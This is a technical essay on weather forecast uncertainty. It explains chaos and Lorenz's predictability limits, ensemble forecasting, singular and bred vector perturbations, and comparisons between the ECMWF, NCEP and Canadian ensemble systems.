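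In a climate-like task, by contrast, the decision comes up once, the archive is effectively empty, and the model will be obsolete long before the outcome is known. Berger and Smith's examples include designing a high-speed railway and choosing which new aircraft to build. They consider it implausible that today's models could predict the temperature of the hottest day in 2094, or that anyone could quantify the uncertainty of such a prediction.

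Seasonal forecasts lie in between. Each year adds one winter's average temperature to compare with a forecast, so running the current model for 40 past winters gives only 40 pairs of forecast and outcome. Those are enough to estimate the model's bias and, roughly, the spread of its errors, but far too few to tell whether the errors are larger in some kinds of winter than in others.

When the archive is small, statisticians may try to use errors from related cases. Berger and Smith describe an example with a computer model of the forces on a car's suspension. Engineers drove a test vehicle seven times over a road with two potholes, ran the model 65 times with different settings, and used both to estimate how the model's force curve differed from the real one. They then applied that estimated error to a different vehicle, without using any of its test data. At the hardest impact, the model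 alone was far from the measured force, but the corrected forecast matched it. A couple of seconds later, the force on the real vehicle dipped in a way that no earlier drive or model run had shown, and the corrected forecast and its 90% band missed the dip. Berger is generally more hopeful than Smith about such methods, but they agree that this problem was simple compared with the climate, and that estimating a model's error so well is unlikely in a truly complex problem.

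## How small starting errors grow, and why ensembles sample them

Dressing gives a single run a spread based on the errors of past forecasts, regardless of the current weather. To adjust that spread to current conditions, forecasters need to know how fast those conditions enlarge a small error in the starting state. A one-variable model shows how much this rate can vary.

The variable x lies between 0 and 1, and at each step the model replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Every run that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.64 and then to 0.9216. Suppose an instrument reads 0.2 when the true state is 0.2001, an error of one part in 2,000. The table shows 15 steps of a run from each value.

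| Step | Run from 0.2 | Run from 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.6400 | 0.6402 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.9216 | 0.9213 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.2890 | 0.2899 | 0.0009 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.5854 | 0.5815 | 0.0039 |
| 6 | 0.9708 | 0.9734 | 0.0026 |
| 7 | 0.1133 | 0.1034 | 0.0099 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.0312 |
| 9 | 0.9616 | 0.9332 | 0.0283 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
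| 11 | 0.5039 | 0.7484 | 0.2444 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 | 0.2467 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |
| 14 | 0.0010 | 0.7630 | 0.7621 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.7232 | 0.7193 |

The runs differ by less than 0.01 for seven steps. By step 13 one is almost at 0 and the other is at 0.74, so the run from the measured value no longer helps to predict the true run.

The gap grows unevenly, and at steps 6 and 9 it shrinks. If two runs are at x and x + δ, the gap after the next step is (4 − 8x)δ − 4δ². While δ is small, the last term hardly matters, so each step multiplies the gap by about |4 − 8x|, the steepness of the curve 4x(1 − x). At step 5, x is 0.585 and the steepness is 0.68, so the gap falls from 0.0039 to 0.0026. At step 7, x is 0.113 and the steepness is 3.1, so the gap triples. Small errors shrink when x is between 0.375 and 0.625, and almost quadruple when x is near 0 or 1.

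Over a long run, the gap doubles at each step on average, so an error of 0.0001 grows to nearly the size of the whole range in about 13 steps. An instrument ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only three or four steps. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the central property of chaos.

After three steps, runs started from 0.10 and 0.11 are 0.11 apart, so the starting error of 0.01 has grown elevenfold. Runs from 0.50 and 0.51, with the same starting error, are only 0.006 apart, closer than they began. This is a simple example of flow-dependent uncertainty, which varies with the starting state. A dressing of constant width would give both forecasts the same uncertainty, but a second run from a nearby start shows the difference without an archive of past forecasts.

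### From three equations to the weather

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a system closer to the weather. He reduced a set of equations for convection, the overturning of a fluid heated from below, to three variables. Almost all the solutions were irregular and never repeated, and small changes grew in all of them.

He also gave a general reason why the two properties go together. A system that stays within fixed bounds must eventually come close to a state it has already passed through. If small differences stayed small, it would then nearly repeat its earlier course. In a bounded system that never settles into such repetition, small differences must therefore grow. The weather does not seem to repeat itself, and every observation of it contains some error, so Lorenz concluded that acceptable forecasts of the distant future may well be impossible.

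Full weather models behave the same way. Du (2007), in *Uncertainty and Ensemble Forecast*, shows two 63-hour forecasts from one US regional model that started from slightly different states. One has a deep low with a pressure below 976 hPa, while the other has a ridge of high pressure over the same area, at around 1,008 hPa.

Nobody can start the real atmosphere twice to see how fast two copies of it drift apart. *Predicting the uncertainty of numerical weather forecasts* (Ehrendorfer, 1997) describes how Lorenz instead searched five years of weather records for pairs of days that were nearly alike. The best pairs were not very close, but by extrapolating from them he estimated that small errors double in about 2.5 days. Van den Dool later estimated that it would take some 10³⁰ years of observations to find two states of the Northern Hemisphere that match to within measurement error.

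Researchers have therefore relied mostly on models. The usual practice, as Lorenz (1982) describes it, is to start two runs from similar states, treat one as correct, and measure the other's error against it. He did this with ECMWF's archive for the winter of 1980–81, pairing forecasts for the same day that were issued one day apart, and again estimated a doubling time of about 2.5 days. By 1995 the estimate from a finer ECMWF model was 1.5 days, although its forecasts were more accurate, with one-day errors in the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface down from about 25 to 15 metres. Ehrendorfer suggests that the finer grid was at least part of the reason for the faster growth, since errors double more quickly on smaller scales.

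### A limit that better observations cannot remove

In the one-variable model, each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by one step, with no limit. The atmosphere may have a limit. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids are deterministic in form but cannot be distinguished by observation from systems governed partly by chance. An error in such a fluid starts in the smallest eddies, spreads to larger ones, and reaches the largest after a limited time, however small it was at first. According to Slingo and Palmer (2011), in *Uncertainty in weather and climate prediction*, Lorenz's results showed that errors the size of a cumulus cloud reach the scale of weather systems in two days and the largest scales in two weeks.

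*Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) describes how errors spread from small scales to large ones. The calculation divides the motions of the atmosphere into scales, each half the size of the one before, numbered K = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Lorenz found that the time an error takes to pass from scale K + 1 up to scale K is proportional to 2^(−βK), with β = 2/3 for the atmosphere. Each step therefore takes 0.63 times as long as the step after it. If the last step takes a day, the one before takes 0.63 days, the one before that takes 0.40, and the whole series, continued down to infinitely small scales, adds up to 2.7 days. The model gave a limit of predictability of slightly over two weeks for the atmosphere.

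The value of β depends on how the wind's energy is distributed over scales. Let k be the number of waves per unit distance and E(k) the energy at that scale. The only way to combine k and E(k) into a time is (k³E)^(−1/2). Over the range that matters, E falls roughly as k^(−5/3), which makes the time proportional to k^(−2/3). If E fell as k^(−3), the time would be the same at every scale. The series would then have no finite sum, and reducing the starting errors could extend forecasts indefinitely.

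One objection to the theory is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow, which naturally produce the steeper spectrum, but combined them with the shallower one. Rotunno and Snyder examined this mismatch in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, and Leung and colleagues cite their finding that the slope of the spectrum matters far more than the type of equation. Another objection is that a finite limit seems to conflict with a mathematical proof that, in two-dimensional flow with viscosity, the error at any later time is at most a fixed multiple of the starting error. Leung and colleagues found that the two results are compatible. When the spectrum is shallower than k^(−3), the multiple keeps growing as a model includes smaller scales, until the grid is fine enough to show the scales at which viscosity smooths the motion away, which is far finer than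 the grid of any weather model.

The two-week limit is a practical one derived from an idealised model, although recent studies with operational weather models have found similar values. It applies to the detailed weather of a particular day. Averages over weeks and the slow influence of the oceans can remain predictable for longer.

Lorenz wrote, in a line quoted by Slingo and Palmer, that one flap of a gull's wings might change the weather permanently. Later versions replaced the gull with a butterfly, and people now use "butterfly effect" for two results. The 1963 result is that small errors grow. The 1969 result, which is much stronger, is that reducing those errors eventually stops extending how far ahead we can forecast.

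### An exact equation for the probability

Errors grow in these systems without any randomness in the model. To get a probability forecast from a deterministic model, one only has to replace the single starting state with a distribution of possible ones. Let ρ(X, t) be the probability density at state X and time t, so that ρ multiplied by a small volume around X is the probability that the true state lies in that volume. If the model is dX/dt = F(X), the density obeys the Liouville equation:

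∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρF) = 0

The first term is the rate at which the density changes at a fixed state X. The product ρF is the flow of probability past X, and ∇·(ρF) is the net rate, per unit volume, at which probability leaves a small region around X. The equation means that the probability in a region changes only when possible states cross its boundary, because, as Ehrendorfer notes, possible states cannot appear or vanish. The same rule holds for the mass of air.

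The equation has an exact solution. The density at X is the starting density at the one state that leads to X, divided by the factor by which the model has stretched a small volume around that state. Suppose the control run gives the grower a minimum of 1.5 °C four days ahead, and the starting error has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If small errors double every two days, the standard deviation after four days is 2 °C, the curve is a quarter as high, and the chance of frost is 23%. In calmer weather, when errors double only every four days, the standard deviation is 1 °C and the chance of frost is 7%. The control run and the starting uncertainty are the same in both cases, but the grower whose threshold is 10% should protect the orchard only in the first.

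The density describes what forecasters know about the state of the atmosphere, not chance in its physics. Smith (2006) explains in *Predictability past, predictability present* why even an intelligence with a perfect model, unlimited computing power and a very long record of observations would need a density. If the observations contain any noise, a set of starting states fits them, and the intelligence cannot tell from the record which one is true. The best possible forecast is therefore a probability, even though the system is deterministic.

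The Liouville equation is linear in ρ even when the model is nonlinear, but solving it is impractical for a model with many variables. Storing ρ with only ten values for each variable takes 1,000 numbers for Lorenz's three equations. For a model with ten million variables, the count is a 1 followed by ten million zeros. Palmer adds that forecasters do not know the starting distribution well.

### From Epstein's equations to Leith's sample

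Epstein (1969), in *Stochastic dynamic prediction*, proposed to forecast only a summary of the distribution: the mean of each variable, its variance, and the covariances that describe how errors in different variables go together. The one-variable model shows how this works. If the possible values of x have mean m and variance v, the mean after one step is

4m(1 − m) − 4v

With m = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of all possible runs goes to 0.96, while the single run from 0.5 goes to 1. The single run leaves out the variance, so Epstein called a deterministic forecast a very low order of approximation.

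The variance then needs its own equation, which contains averages of third and fourth powers of x. Those averages need equations with still higher powers, and so on. This is known as the closure problem, and Epstein had to end the chain with an assumption about the higher terms. In tests on a small set of equations, his method gave significantly smaller mean squared errors than the deterministic forecast and extended the range of useful forecasts, but it needed much more calculation.

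For a weather model the amount of calculation is prohibitive, because ten million variables have ten million means and about 50 trillion variances and covariances. A historical review published by ECMWF treats this growth in size as a bigger problem than the closure.

In 1974 Leith suggested a much simpler approach, the Monte Carlo method. The forecaster draws a random sample of starting states from the initial distribution, runs the unaltered deterministic model from each, and uses the resulting states as a sample of the forecast distribution. This method needs no closure assumption, because the runs simulate how the distribution changes shape.

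According to Du, Leith found that as few as eight members give an adequate mean, although estimating the variance may take more. If the true state is one more draw from the same distribution as the members, with variance σ², a single random member has an average squared error of 2σ², since both it and the truth vary around the mean. The average of M members has an average squared error of σ²(1 + 1/M), which is 1.125σ² for eight members. Eight members therefore give seven eighths of the improvement that an infinite number would bring. Estimating the spread accurately takes more members. For a bell curve, the standard deviation estimated from eight members is typically off by about 27%, and from 50 members by about 10%.

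Forecasting centres took nearly two decades to put the idea into daily use. Ehrendorfer attributes the delay to slow computers, the lack of an accepted way to choose the starting states, and model errors that seemed too large for the results to be useful. ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction both began operational ensembles in December 1992. Their samples were not purely random because of how the centres built the perturbations.

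### Counting members

A forecaster gets the probability of an event by counting the ensemble members in which it occurs. If tonight's minimum is at or below 0 °C in 8 of the 50 members, the chance of frost is 8/50, or 16%. The forecaster can count the same members for any other event, such as a minimum below −3 °C.

Another 50 members from the same starting distribution would probably give a slightly different count. If p is the probability that an infinite ensemble would give and M is the number of members, the standard error of the count is

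√(p(1 − p)/M)

For p = 16% and M = 50 this is 5.2 percentage points. An error of that size would not change the decision of the grower with a 50% threshold, but it could change the decision of the grower with a 10% threshold. On about one in six nights when the true probability is 16%, five or fewer of the 50 members will forecast frost, and that grower will leave the orchard unprotected.

The probability of a rare event is much harder to estimate. The next table gives the standard error for 50 members, the chance that none of them shows the event, and the number of members needed to reduce the standard error to a fifth of the event's probability.

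| True probability | Standard error, 50 members | Chance that no member shows it | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 5.2 points | 0.02% | about 130 |
| 5% | 3.1 points | 8% | 475 |
| 1% | 1.4 points | 61% | about 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 points | 95% | about 25,000 |

An event can therefore still happen when no ensemble member shows it. If its true probability were 5.8%, none of 50 members would show it one time in 20. Counting members gives little help to a grower who ought to protect crops at a 2% risk of frost.

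Forecasters can estimate a probability more accurately than by counting members when they know the rough shape of the distribution. If the members come from a bell curve, fitting one to them and calculating the area below 0 °C cuts the standard error for a 1% event from 1.4 to about 0.7 percentage points. The fit also gives a small probability, instead of zero, when no member reaches the threshold. But the improvement depends on the shape being right far out in the tail, where the ensemble has few or no members to check it.

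The average of the members can hide a risk that a count of them would show. Palmer, in *Predictability of Weather and Climate*, imagines a world that follows Lorenz's three equations, with frost in one half of the range of states and none in the other. A builder there wants to lay concrete, which frost would ruin. In one forecast, most members stay in the frost-free half and a few cross over, so the average indicates no frost. A builder who relies on the average ignores a real risk, whose importance depends on what the concrete costs.

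### More members or a finer grid

Fifty members need 50 times the computing time of one run on the same grid, and a centre could use that time for a single run on a finer grid instead. Halving the grid spacing in both horizontal directions gives the model four times as many points and halves the time step, so a run takes about eight times as much computing time. By this rule, the computing time for 50 members on a 9 km grid would be enough for one run on a grid of about 2.4 km with the same number of vertical levels.

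*Demonstrating the value of larger ensembles in forecasting physical systems* (2016) describes a long debate in meteorology over how to divide computing time between the complexity of the model, the size of the ensemble and the estimate of the starting state. Palmer argues that the best division depends on the user. People with a low cost-loss ratio act on small probabilities, which a small ensemble estimates badly, so they may gain more from extra members. People with a high ratio act only when an event is likely, and they may gain more from a finer model that represents the weather better. The grower with cheap heaters and the one with expensive heaters may therefore be better served by different forecasting systems.

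### What members add to a dressed run

Du calls the flow-dependent part of the uncertainty the "error of the day". Two European storms show how much it can vary. Palmer compares 42-hour ensemble forecasts for Lothar, which crossed the continent in December 1999, and for a storm that crossed the United Kingdom in October 2002. For Lothar, ECMWF's best single forecast had only a weak trough. Some members agreed with it, but a minority developed an intense storm over France. The single forecast and most members predicted the 2002 storm. At the same lead time, a dressed run would have drawn on roughly the same archive of past errors for both storms.

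Slingo and Palmer make the same point with the storm that hit England in October 1987. The BBC forecaster Michael Fish had told viewers not to worry about a hurricane, relying on a single run that gave no warning. In a 50-member ensemble for the same storm, 66 hours ahead, a substantial fraction of members developed a deep depression. Forecasters picked these well-known storms afterwards, so the cases illustrate what an ensemble can do but cannot show how often its probabilities are right.

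Each ensemble member is also a complete history of the weather, consistent from day to day and place to place. Smith explains why this matters with the example of Charlotte, who produces electricity from natural gas. In Britain, the law diverts gas from industrial users to households when demand is high, so she wants to fill her reserve tanks before a long cold spell. Her forecast gives a 10% chance of a cold day on each of four consecutive days.

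She cannot work out the chance of a four-day cold spell from that forecast. With 50 members, 10% means that five of them are cold each day. If the same five are cold on all four days, the chance of a cold spell is also 10%. If a different five are cold each day, no member has a cold spell, even though the daily forecasts are the same.

Separately dressed runs would not determine the chance of the spell, just as they did not for the grower's two orchards, and the Schaake shuffle would add only the usual tendency of cold days to cluster. The ensemble members can also show whether the cold air in this week's forecast is likely to stay, because each member carries its own cold air forward from one day to the next.

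An ensemble can also give the probability that several conditions occur together. Palmer gives the example of container ships, some of which can start to resonate when the swell is higher than 4 metres and its period is between 14 and 17 seconds. Forecasters can estimate this risk by counting the ensemble members that meet both conditions, but not from a separate probability for each.

The number of usable members falls quickly with each added condition, however. Suppose Charlotte also has wind turbines and wants to know how strong the wind will be if it is cold. She can use only the five cold members, which are too few to give a good distribution. Adding a condition on humidity might leave one or none. Smith expected that ensembles large enough for such conditional probabilities would remain out of reach for quite some time, even if the forecasts were otherwise perfect.

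### What has to be true

The sampling error formula measures how close the count comes to the result of an infinite ensemble. That result is right only if the starting states come from a distribution that correctly describes the errors in the analysis. For the night when small errors double every two days, suppose the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.25 °C but the real starting errors have one of 0.5 °C. After four days the members have a spread of 1 °C instead of 2 °C, and they give a 7% chance of frost instead of 23%. Using a thousand members would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate of 7% more precise.

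The model must also be perfect, meaning that the real atmosphere follows the same equation as the members. If both conditions hold, the true state is one more draw from the distribution that produced the members and is statistically indistinguishable from them. Smith calls such a forecast accountable because its only flaw is the finite number of members. Ehrendorfer points out that with an imperfect model, the true state might not belong to the forecast distribution, even if the starting distribution was correct and the sample unlimited.

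In 1997 Ehrendorfer reported the common belief that errors in the starting state dominate at first, that the two to five days ahead see about equal contributions from starting-state and model errors, and that model errors dominate later. He added that this is hard to show directly because the two kinds of error interact. Smith wrote in 2006 that he and his colleagues had not found any physical system for which accountable forecasts were available.

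## How the starting perturbations are chosen

Leith's method draws starting states from the distribution of errors in the analysis, but no forecasting centre knows that distribution. Centres estimate it from the error statistics of their instruments and short forecasts, and those statistics are uncertain too. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, give the example of winds inferred by tracking features in satellite images. The errors of two such winds can be correlated at distances of up to about 800 km, but most assimilation schemes of the time treated them as independent. Treating them this way counts the same information more than once, so the scheme underestimates the error in its analysis.

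Another difficulty is that a state with ten million variables can be wrong in ten million independent ways, while an ensemble of 50 members can sample at most 50 of them.

Most random noise added at every grid point does not grow. Toth and Kalnay (1995) explain in *Ensemble Forecasting at NMC and the Breeding Method* that random errors decay at first and turn into growing patterns only after a day or two. In one atmospheric model with 1,449 variables, researchers found only about 100 directions in which small errors grow over the long run. Noise spread evenly over all the variables would put roughly 7% of its variance in those directions. The members would stay too close together in the first days, and the grower would get frost probabilities near 0 or 1 on nights when the outcome was uncertain.

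### Singular vectors

ECMWF originally calculated which perturbations would grow fastest over a set period and used only those. *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (Molteni, Buizza and colleagues, 1996) describes this method.

While a perturbation x is small, the model's effect on it over a fixed period is a multiplication by a matrix M, which meteorologists call the propagator. Take a system with two variables and

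M = [[2, 3], [0, 0.5]]

so that a perturbation (a, b) becomes (2a + 3b, 0.5b). The perturbation (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), which is the same pattern at twice the size. It is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue 2. The other eigenvector, (−1, 0.5), halves in each period. The eigenvalues suggest that no perturbation can do better than double, but (0, 1) becomes (3, 0.5), which is 3.04 times as long.

The fastest-growing perturbation is the vector v that maximises the length of Mv divided by the length of v. It is the eigenvector of MᵀM with the largest eigenvalue, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Here MᵀM = [[4, 6], [6, 9.25]]. Its eigenvalues are 13.17 and 0.076, and their square roots, 3.63 and 0.28, are the singular values of M. The fastest-growing perturbation, called the leading singular vector, is (0.55, 0.84), and M turns it into (3.61, 0.42).

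The singular vector can outgrow both eigenvectors because they are not at right angles. It is the sum of 2.22 × (1, 0) and 1.67 × (−1, 0.5), two large pieces that partly cancel. After one period the first piece has doubled and the second has halved, so little cancellation is left. This burst happens only once, and over the next three periods the perturbation grows by factors of 2.33, 2.07 and 2.02.

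For a weather model, M is far too large to store. Programmers instead use the model's code to derive a tangent-linear model, which calculates Mx, and an adjoint model, which calculates Mᵀx. Running the first forward and then the second backward multiplies a perturbation by MᵀM, and repeating this turns the perturbation toward the leading singular vector. In the example, one pass takes (1, 0) to (4, 6), which points along (0.55, 0.83). ECMWF uses the Lanczos algorithm, a more efficient version of this method.

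The answer depends on how one measures length. Leutbecher and Palmer define the growth factor as ‖Mv‖_f / ‖v‖_i, with

‖x‖_i² = xᵀC₀⁻¹x and ‖x‖_f² = xᵀDx

Here C₀ is the estimated covariance matrix of the starting errors, and D sets the weights of the forecast errors. When C₀ defines the length of a starting perturbation and the errors are bell-shaped, perturbations of equal length are equally likely. The leading singular vectors then evolve into the patterns that account for most of the forecast error. The example above gave both variables the same starting uncertainty. If observations instead determine the second variable five times as accurately as the first, the fastest-growing perturbation is (0.96, 0.06), and its growth factor is only 2.09. The method still requires a good estimate of the starting errors, since a poor C₀ gives the wrong directions.

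ECMWF has used total energy, a weighted sum of squared wind, temperature and surface pressure perturbations, in place of a proper C₀. Leutbecher and Palmer call total energy a rather crude representation because it ignores where and when the analysis is more accurate. When ECMWF tried singular vectors based on a more sophisticated estimate of the analysis error, the probability forecasts did not improve.

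The period was 48 hours because the linear approximation holds for only one or two days on large scales, while a shorter period might miss perturbations that go on growing. By 2007 ECMWF was calculating the leading 50 singular vectors for each hemisphere, on a grid of about 300 km. It treated the hemispheres separately because most of the vectors would otherwise have fallen in the winter hemisphere, where errors grow faster. It added five vectors for each region around a tropical cyclone. Montani (2002), in *Chaos and Ensemble Forecasting*, estimates that computing the perturbations took about 10% of the ensemble's computing time around 2000.

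In March 1998 ECMWF added evolved singular vectors, the perturbations that grew fastest over the previous 48 hours, taken at the end of that period. It did so because the singular vectors that will grow during the forecast are not necessarily errors that have already grown. In the example, the evolved vector points along (0.99, 0.12), close to the direction in which perturbations double.

To make a member, ECMWF multiplied each singular vector by a random number from a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations, and added the results to the analysis. The next member received the same perturbation with the opposite sign, so the mean of the ensemble's starting states equalled the analysis. Typical temperature perturbations were about 0.5 °C, with peaks of about 2 °C.

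Leutbecher (2010), in slides also titled *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, explains that ECMWF chose the width of that bell curve so that the spread matched the error of the ensemble mean, averaged over many forecasts, rather than calculating it from a formula for the analysis error. According to the slides, the perturbations along the leading 50 northern singular vectors had a standard deviation of 6.9 units, while actual 24-hour forecast errors had one of 3.9. An ensemble that perturbs only some directions may need oversized perturbations there to produce enough spread later.

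### Bred vectors

The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) chose perturbations that had grown in the recent past instead of ones predicted to grow in the future. Toth and Kalnay's breeding method starts by adding any small perturbation to the analysis. The centre runs the model from the perturbed and unperturbed states for a short period, such as a day, and subtracts one forecast from the other. It shrinks the difference to the size of the original perturbation, adds it to the next analysis, and repeats the cycle.

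With the matrix above, a perturbation that starts as (0, 1) grows by factors of 3.04, 2.47, 2.10, 2.02 and 2.01 over the first five cycles. It turns towards (1, 0), the direction in which perturbations double each cycle. Any other starting perturbation would do the same, except an exact multiple of (−1, 0.5). Toth and Kalnay found that three or four days of cycling were enough for this in a full weather model.

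The argument for bred vectors is that they should resemble real analysis errors, because the analysis works in much the same way as breeding. Each analysis starts from a short forecast, in which some errors grow and others fade. Observations then shrink the errors without removing them, and the next forecast amplifies what is left. After many cycles, the remaining errors should be mostly growing ones, as in breeding.

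Toth and Kalnay argue that singular vectors represent the fastest temporary growth but are less likely to occur as errors in an analysis. The vector (0.55, 0.84) grows by a factor of 3.63, but a system that has been running for several cycles will rarely contain it. Defenders of singular vectors can reply that an ensemble has to cover the most damaging errors and, as Leutbecher and Palmer argue, that conventional estimates of the analysis error tend to give too little spread.

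Independent breeding cycles keep producing different patterns, partly because storms in different regions grow more or less separately. In a linear system, every cycle would end with the same pattern, and ten members would differ only in its size. The size of the perturbation also matters, because a weather model is nonlinear. Small convective disturbances grow fastest but soon stop growing, so large enough perturbations pick out the slower and larger patterns that matter for a forecast several days ahead.

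Breeding needs only the forecast model, not its adjoint. NCEP began with one breeding cycle and expanded to seven in March 1994. It later rescaled the perturbations region by region, making them larger where the analysis was less certain.

### Sampling the errors of the analysis itself

Canadian forecasters simulated the effect of observation errors more directly, by producing the analysis several times with different errors. Each data assimilation cycle used the real observations plus random noise, drawn to match each instrument's estimated error. The cycles also used different versions of the model and different sea temperatures and surface properties. Each resulting analysis became the starting state of one ensemble member.

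A one-variable case shows why the noise is necessary. Suppose that a short forecast of tonight's temperature has an error variance P and a thermometer reading has an error variance R. The best estimate combines them as

analysis = forecast + K × (reading − forecast), with K = P/(P + R)

and its error variance is PR/(P + R). If both P and R are 1, K is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5. Now let the members' forecasts also have a variance of 1. If every member used the same reading, each would move halfway towards it, and the variance would fall to 0.25, half the correct value. Independent noise with variance R in each member's reading adds K²R, or 0.25, and brings the total to the correct 0.5.

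The ensemble Kalman filter calculates P from the members' own forecasts. When the members disagree about a developing storm, P is large and the observations there get more weight. A small ensemble estimates P badly, though. Two unrelated variables in a 50-member ensemble will typically show a correlation of about 0.14 by chance, so an observation in one country could alter the analysis on another continent. Forecasters therefore suppress correlations over long distances, a step called localisation. They also save computing time by processing the observations in batches. Houtekamer (2007) reports that the Canadian filter used up to 300 observations at a time and that an increase to 900 was planned.

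Square-root filters shrink the members' deviations from the ensemble mean by the right amount without perturbing the observations. In the one-variable example, they multiply each deviation by √0.5. The version that the Met Office used in 2007, the ensemble transform Kalman filter, resembles breeding, except that the rescaling depends on what the observations measured.

The quality of these methods depends on how well they simulate errors. The Canadian centre multiplied its observation perturbations by 1.8 to make up for model errors it could not represent well. Pellerin, Charron and colleagues report that its ensemble began in 1996 with eight members, each with its own version of the model, and grew to 16 in 1999. Maintaining so many versions took a lot of staff time.

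### What ECMWF does now

ECMWF has moved towards sampling the analysis errors while keeping singular vectors. Its main analysis method, 4D-Var, searches for the model run that best fits both the earlier forecast and the observations over a window of several hours. An ensemble of data assimilations repeats 4D-Var with perturbed observations, perturbed sea surface temperatures and random changes to the model. In 2010 Leutbecher described a plan to replace the evolved singular vectors with perturbations from a 10-member ensemble of this kind.

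That ensemble now has 50 members. In its current medium-range system, ECMWF combines their perturbations with singular vectors to make the starting states of the 50 perturbed runs. Random changes to the model during each run represent errors in the model.

Singular vectors would be hard to justify if the assimilation ensemble sampled the true errors perfectly. Leutbecher and Palmer cite a study with Lorenz's three equations which concluded that selecting fast-growing directions is not justified when the distribution of starting errors is available. Both are still used, probably because perturbations from the assimilation ensemble alone grow too little in the first days.

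### Three centres compared

In 2002 ECMWF, NCEP and the Meteorological Service of Canada each ran a different kind of ensemble. *A Comparison of the ECMWF, MSC, and NCEP Global Ensemble Prediction Systems* (Buizza, Houtekamer and colleagues, 2005) evaluates their forecasts from May to July of that year.

| | ECMWF | United States (NCEP) | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting perturbations | singular vectors | bred vectors | perturbed observations |
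| Perturbed members per start time | 50 | 10 | 16 |
| Model | one, with random changes | one, unchanged | versions of two models |
| Forecast length | 10 days | 16 days | 10 days |

The comparison used ten perturbed members from each centre to forecast the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, between 20°N and 80°N. This height shows the large-scale flow. Each centre's forecasts were scored against that centre's own analysis.

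ECMWF's ensemble scored best overall. The US ensemble was competitive for the first few days and then fell behind, probably because it did not represent model errors. By day ten, the Canadian ensemble had nearly caught up with ECMWF's on ensemble-mean error, perhaps because it used several model versions. Each ensemble's mean beat its control run on pattern correlation, except the Canadian ensemble's in the first few days. The gain was equivalent to about 12 hours of lead time at day six and 24 hours at day nine.

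In all three systems the error of the ensemble mean grew faster than the spread, and the spread was too small to capture the observed weather reliably. ECMWF's initial perturbations were on average half the size of the others and about as large as the differences between the three centres' analyses, but they grew fastest. The other two centres started with perturbations larger than the estimated errors, which partly made up for their slow growth. A forecaster who estimated probabilities by counting members from any of the three ensembles would have been overconfident.

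The comparison cannot show which way of choosing perturbations is best, because ECMWF also had the best control run. Buizza and colleagues conclude that an ensemble's performance depends strongly on the quality of the analysis and the model. In an earlier comparison from the winter of 1995–96, the US and ECMWF models had similar grids and similarly skilful control runs. The US ensemble was ahead by half a day to a day over the first five days, and ECMWF's was comparable or better by day ten.

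A fairer test gives every method the same model and the same analysis. Leutbecher's slides summarise several such tests with ECMWF's model. One compared 18-member ensembles perturbed with singular vectors or bred vectors on 46 dates in the winter of 2005–06, with the bred vectors scaled so that both ensembles had the same spread at day three. Another compared singular vectors with NCEP's newer method, a refinement of breeding, using 20-member ensembles on 90 dates. The three methods had very similar skill.

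Leutbecher's team made perturbations from past forecast errors. They took 25 errors from an archive of 24-hour forecasts for the season, removed their average, and both added them to and subtracted them from the day's analysis. These perturbations did not depend on the current weather, yet over 50 winter dates the ensemble was at least as skilful as the one with singular vectors. Unlike noise at single grid points, they had the structure of real forecast errors, and they covered many more directions than the 50 leading singular vectors. But the spread was somewhat too large at first, and an error from a past storm can be added where it makes no physical sense in the current weather. Still, the result suggests that much of the flow-dependent uncertainty comes from how the model amplifies perturbations on the day, and less from how a centre selects them.

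### Are the members worse forecasts than the control?

Feng, Toth and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble forecasting*, question whether perturbing the analysis is worthwhile at all. Toth, one of the two lead authors, developed breeding. The paper's argument starts from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

Let e be the step from the control to the truth, and p the step from the control to a member. The member's squared error is

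|e − p|² = |e|² + |p|² − 2e·p

If p is as large as e on average but independent of it, the last term averages to zero and the member's expected squared error is twice the control's. The member is closer to the truth than the control only when 2e·p is larger than |p|², which requires p to point in largely the same direction as e. The table gives the chance of this when e and p come from the same bell-shaped distribution.

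| Independent directions | Chance that a given member beats the control |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 33 | 0.35% |
| 150 | less than one in 100 million |

Feng and colleagues estimated that errors in the 500 hPa height over the northern middle latitudes have about 33 independent directions, and that errors in the whole state of current models have 150 to 200. They then examined 180 forecasts from the 20-member US ensemble in the winter of 2017–18. Until 3.5 days ahead, even the best member was on average worse than the control. They repeated the test with a randomly chosen member as the truth, which removes the effect of any fault in the model or the perturbation method. The best member was then on average worse than the control until five days ahead, so better perturbations would not solve the problem.

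They also measured Information, their term for the share of the observed departure from the climate average that a forecast reproduces. By this measure, the ensemble members and their mean were about 18 hours behind the control, a gap they equate with eight years of progress in forecasting. They conclude that any user would gain more from the control, with a statistical estimate of its uncertainty, than from the ensemble.

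The results for individual members are convincing, and they matter to anyone who picks one member as the most likely forecast for the next few days. But they are not evidence against estimating probabilities by counting members, because a perfect ensemble has the same property. On the night when the grower's run gives 1.5 °C with a standard error of 2 °C, a value drawn at random from the dressed distribution has a root-mean-square error of 2.8 °C, compared with 2 °C for the run itself. The chance of frost estimated from fifty such draws is still near 23%.

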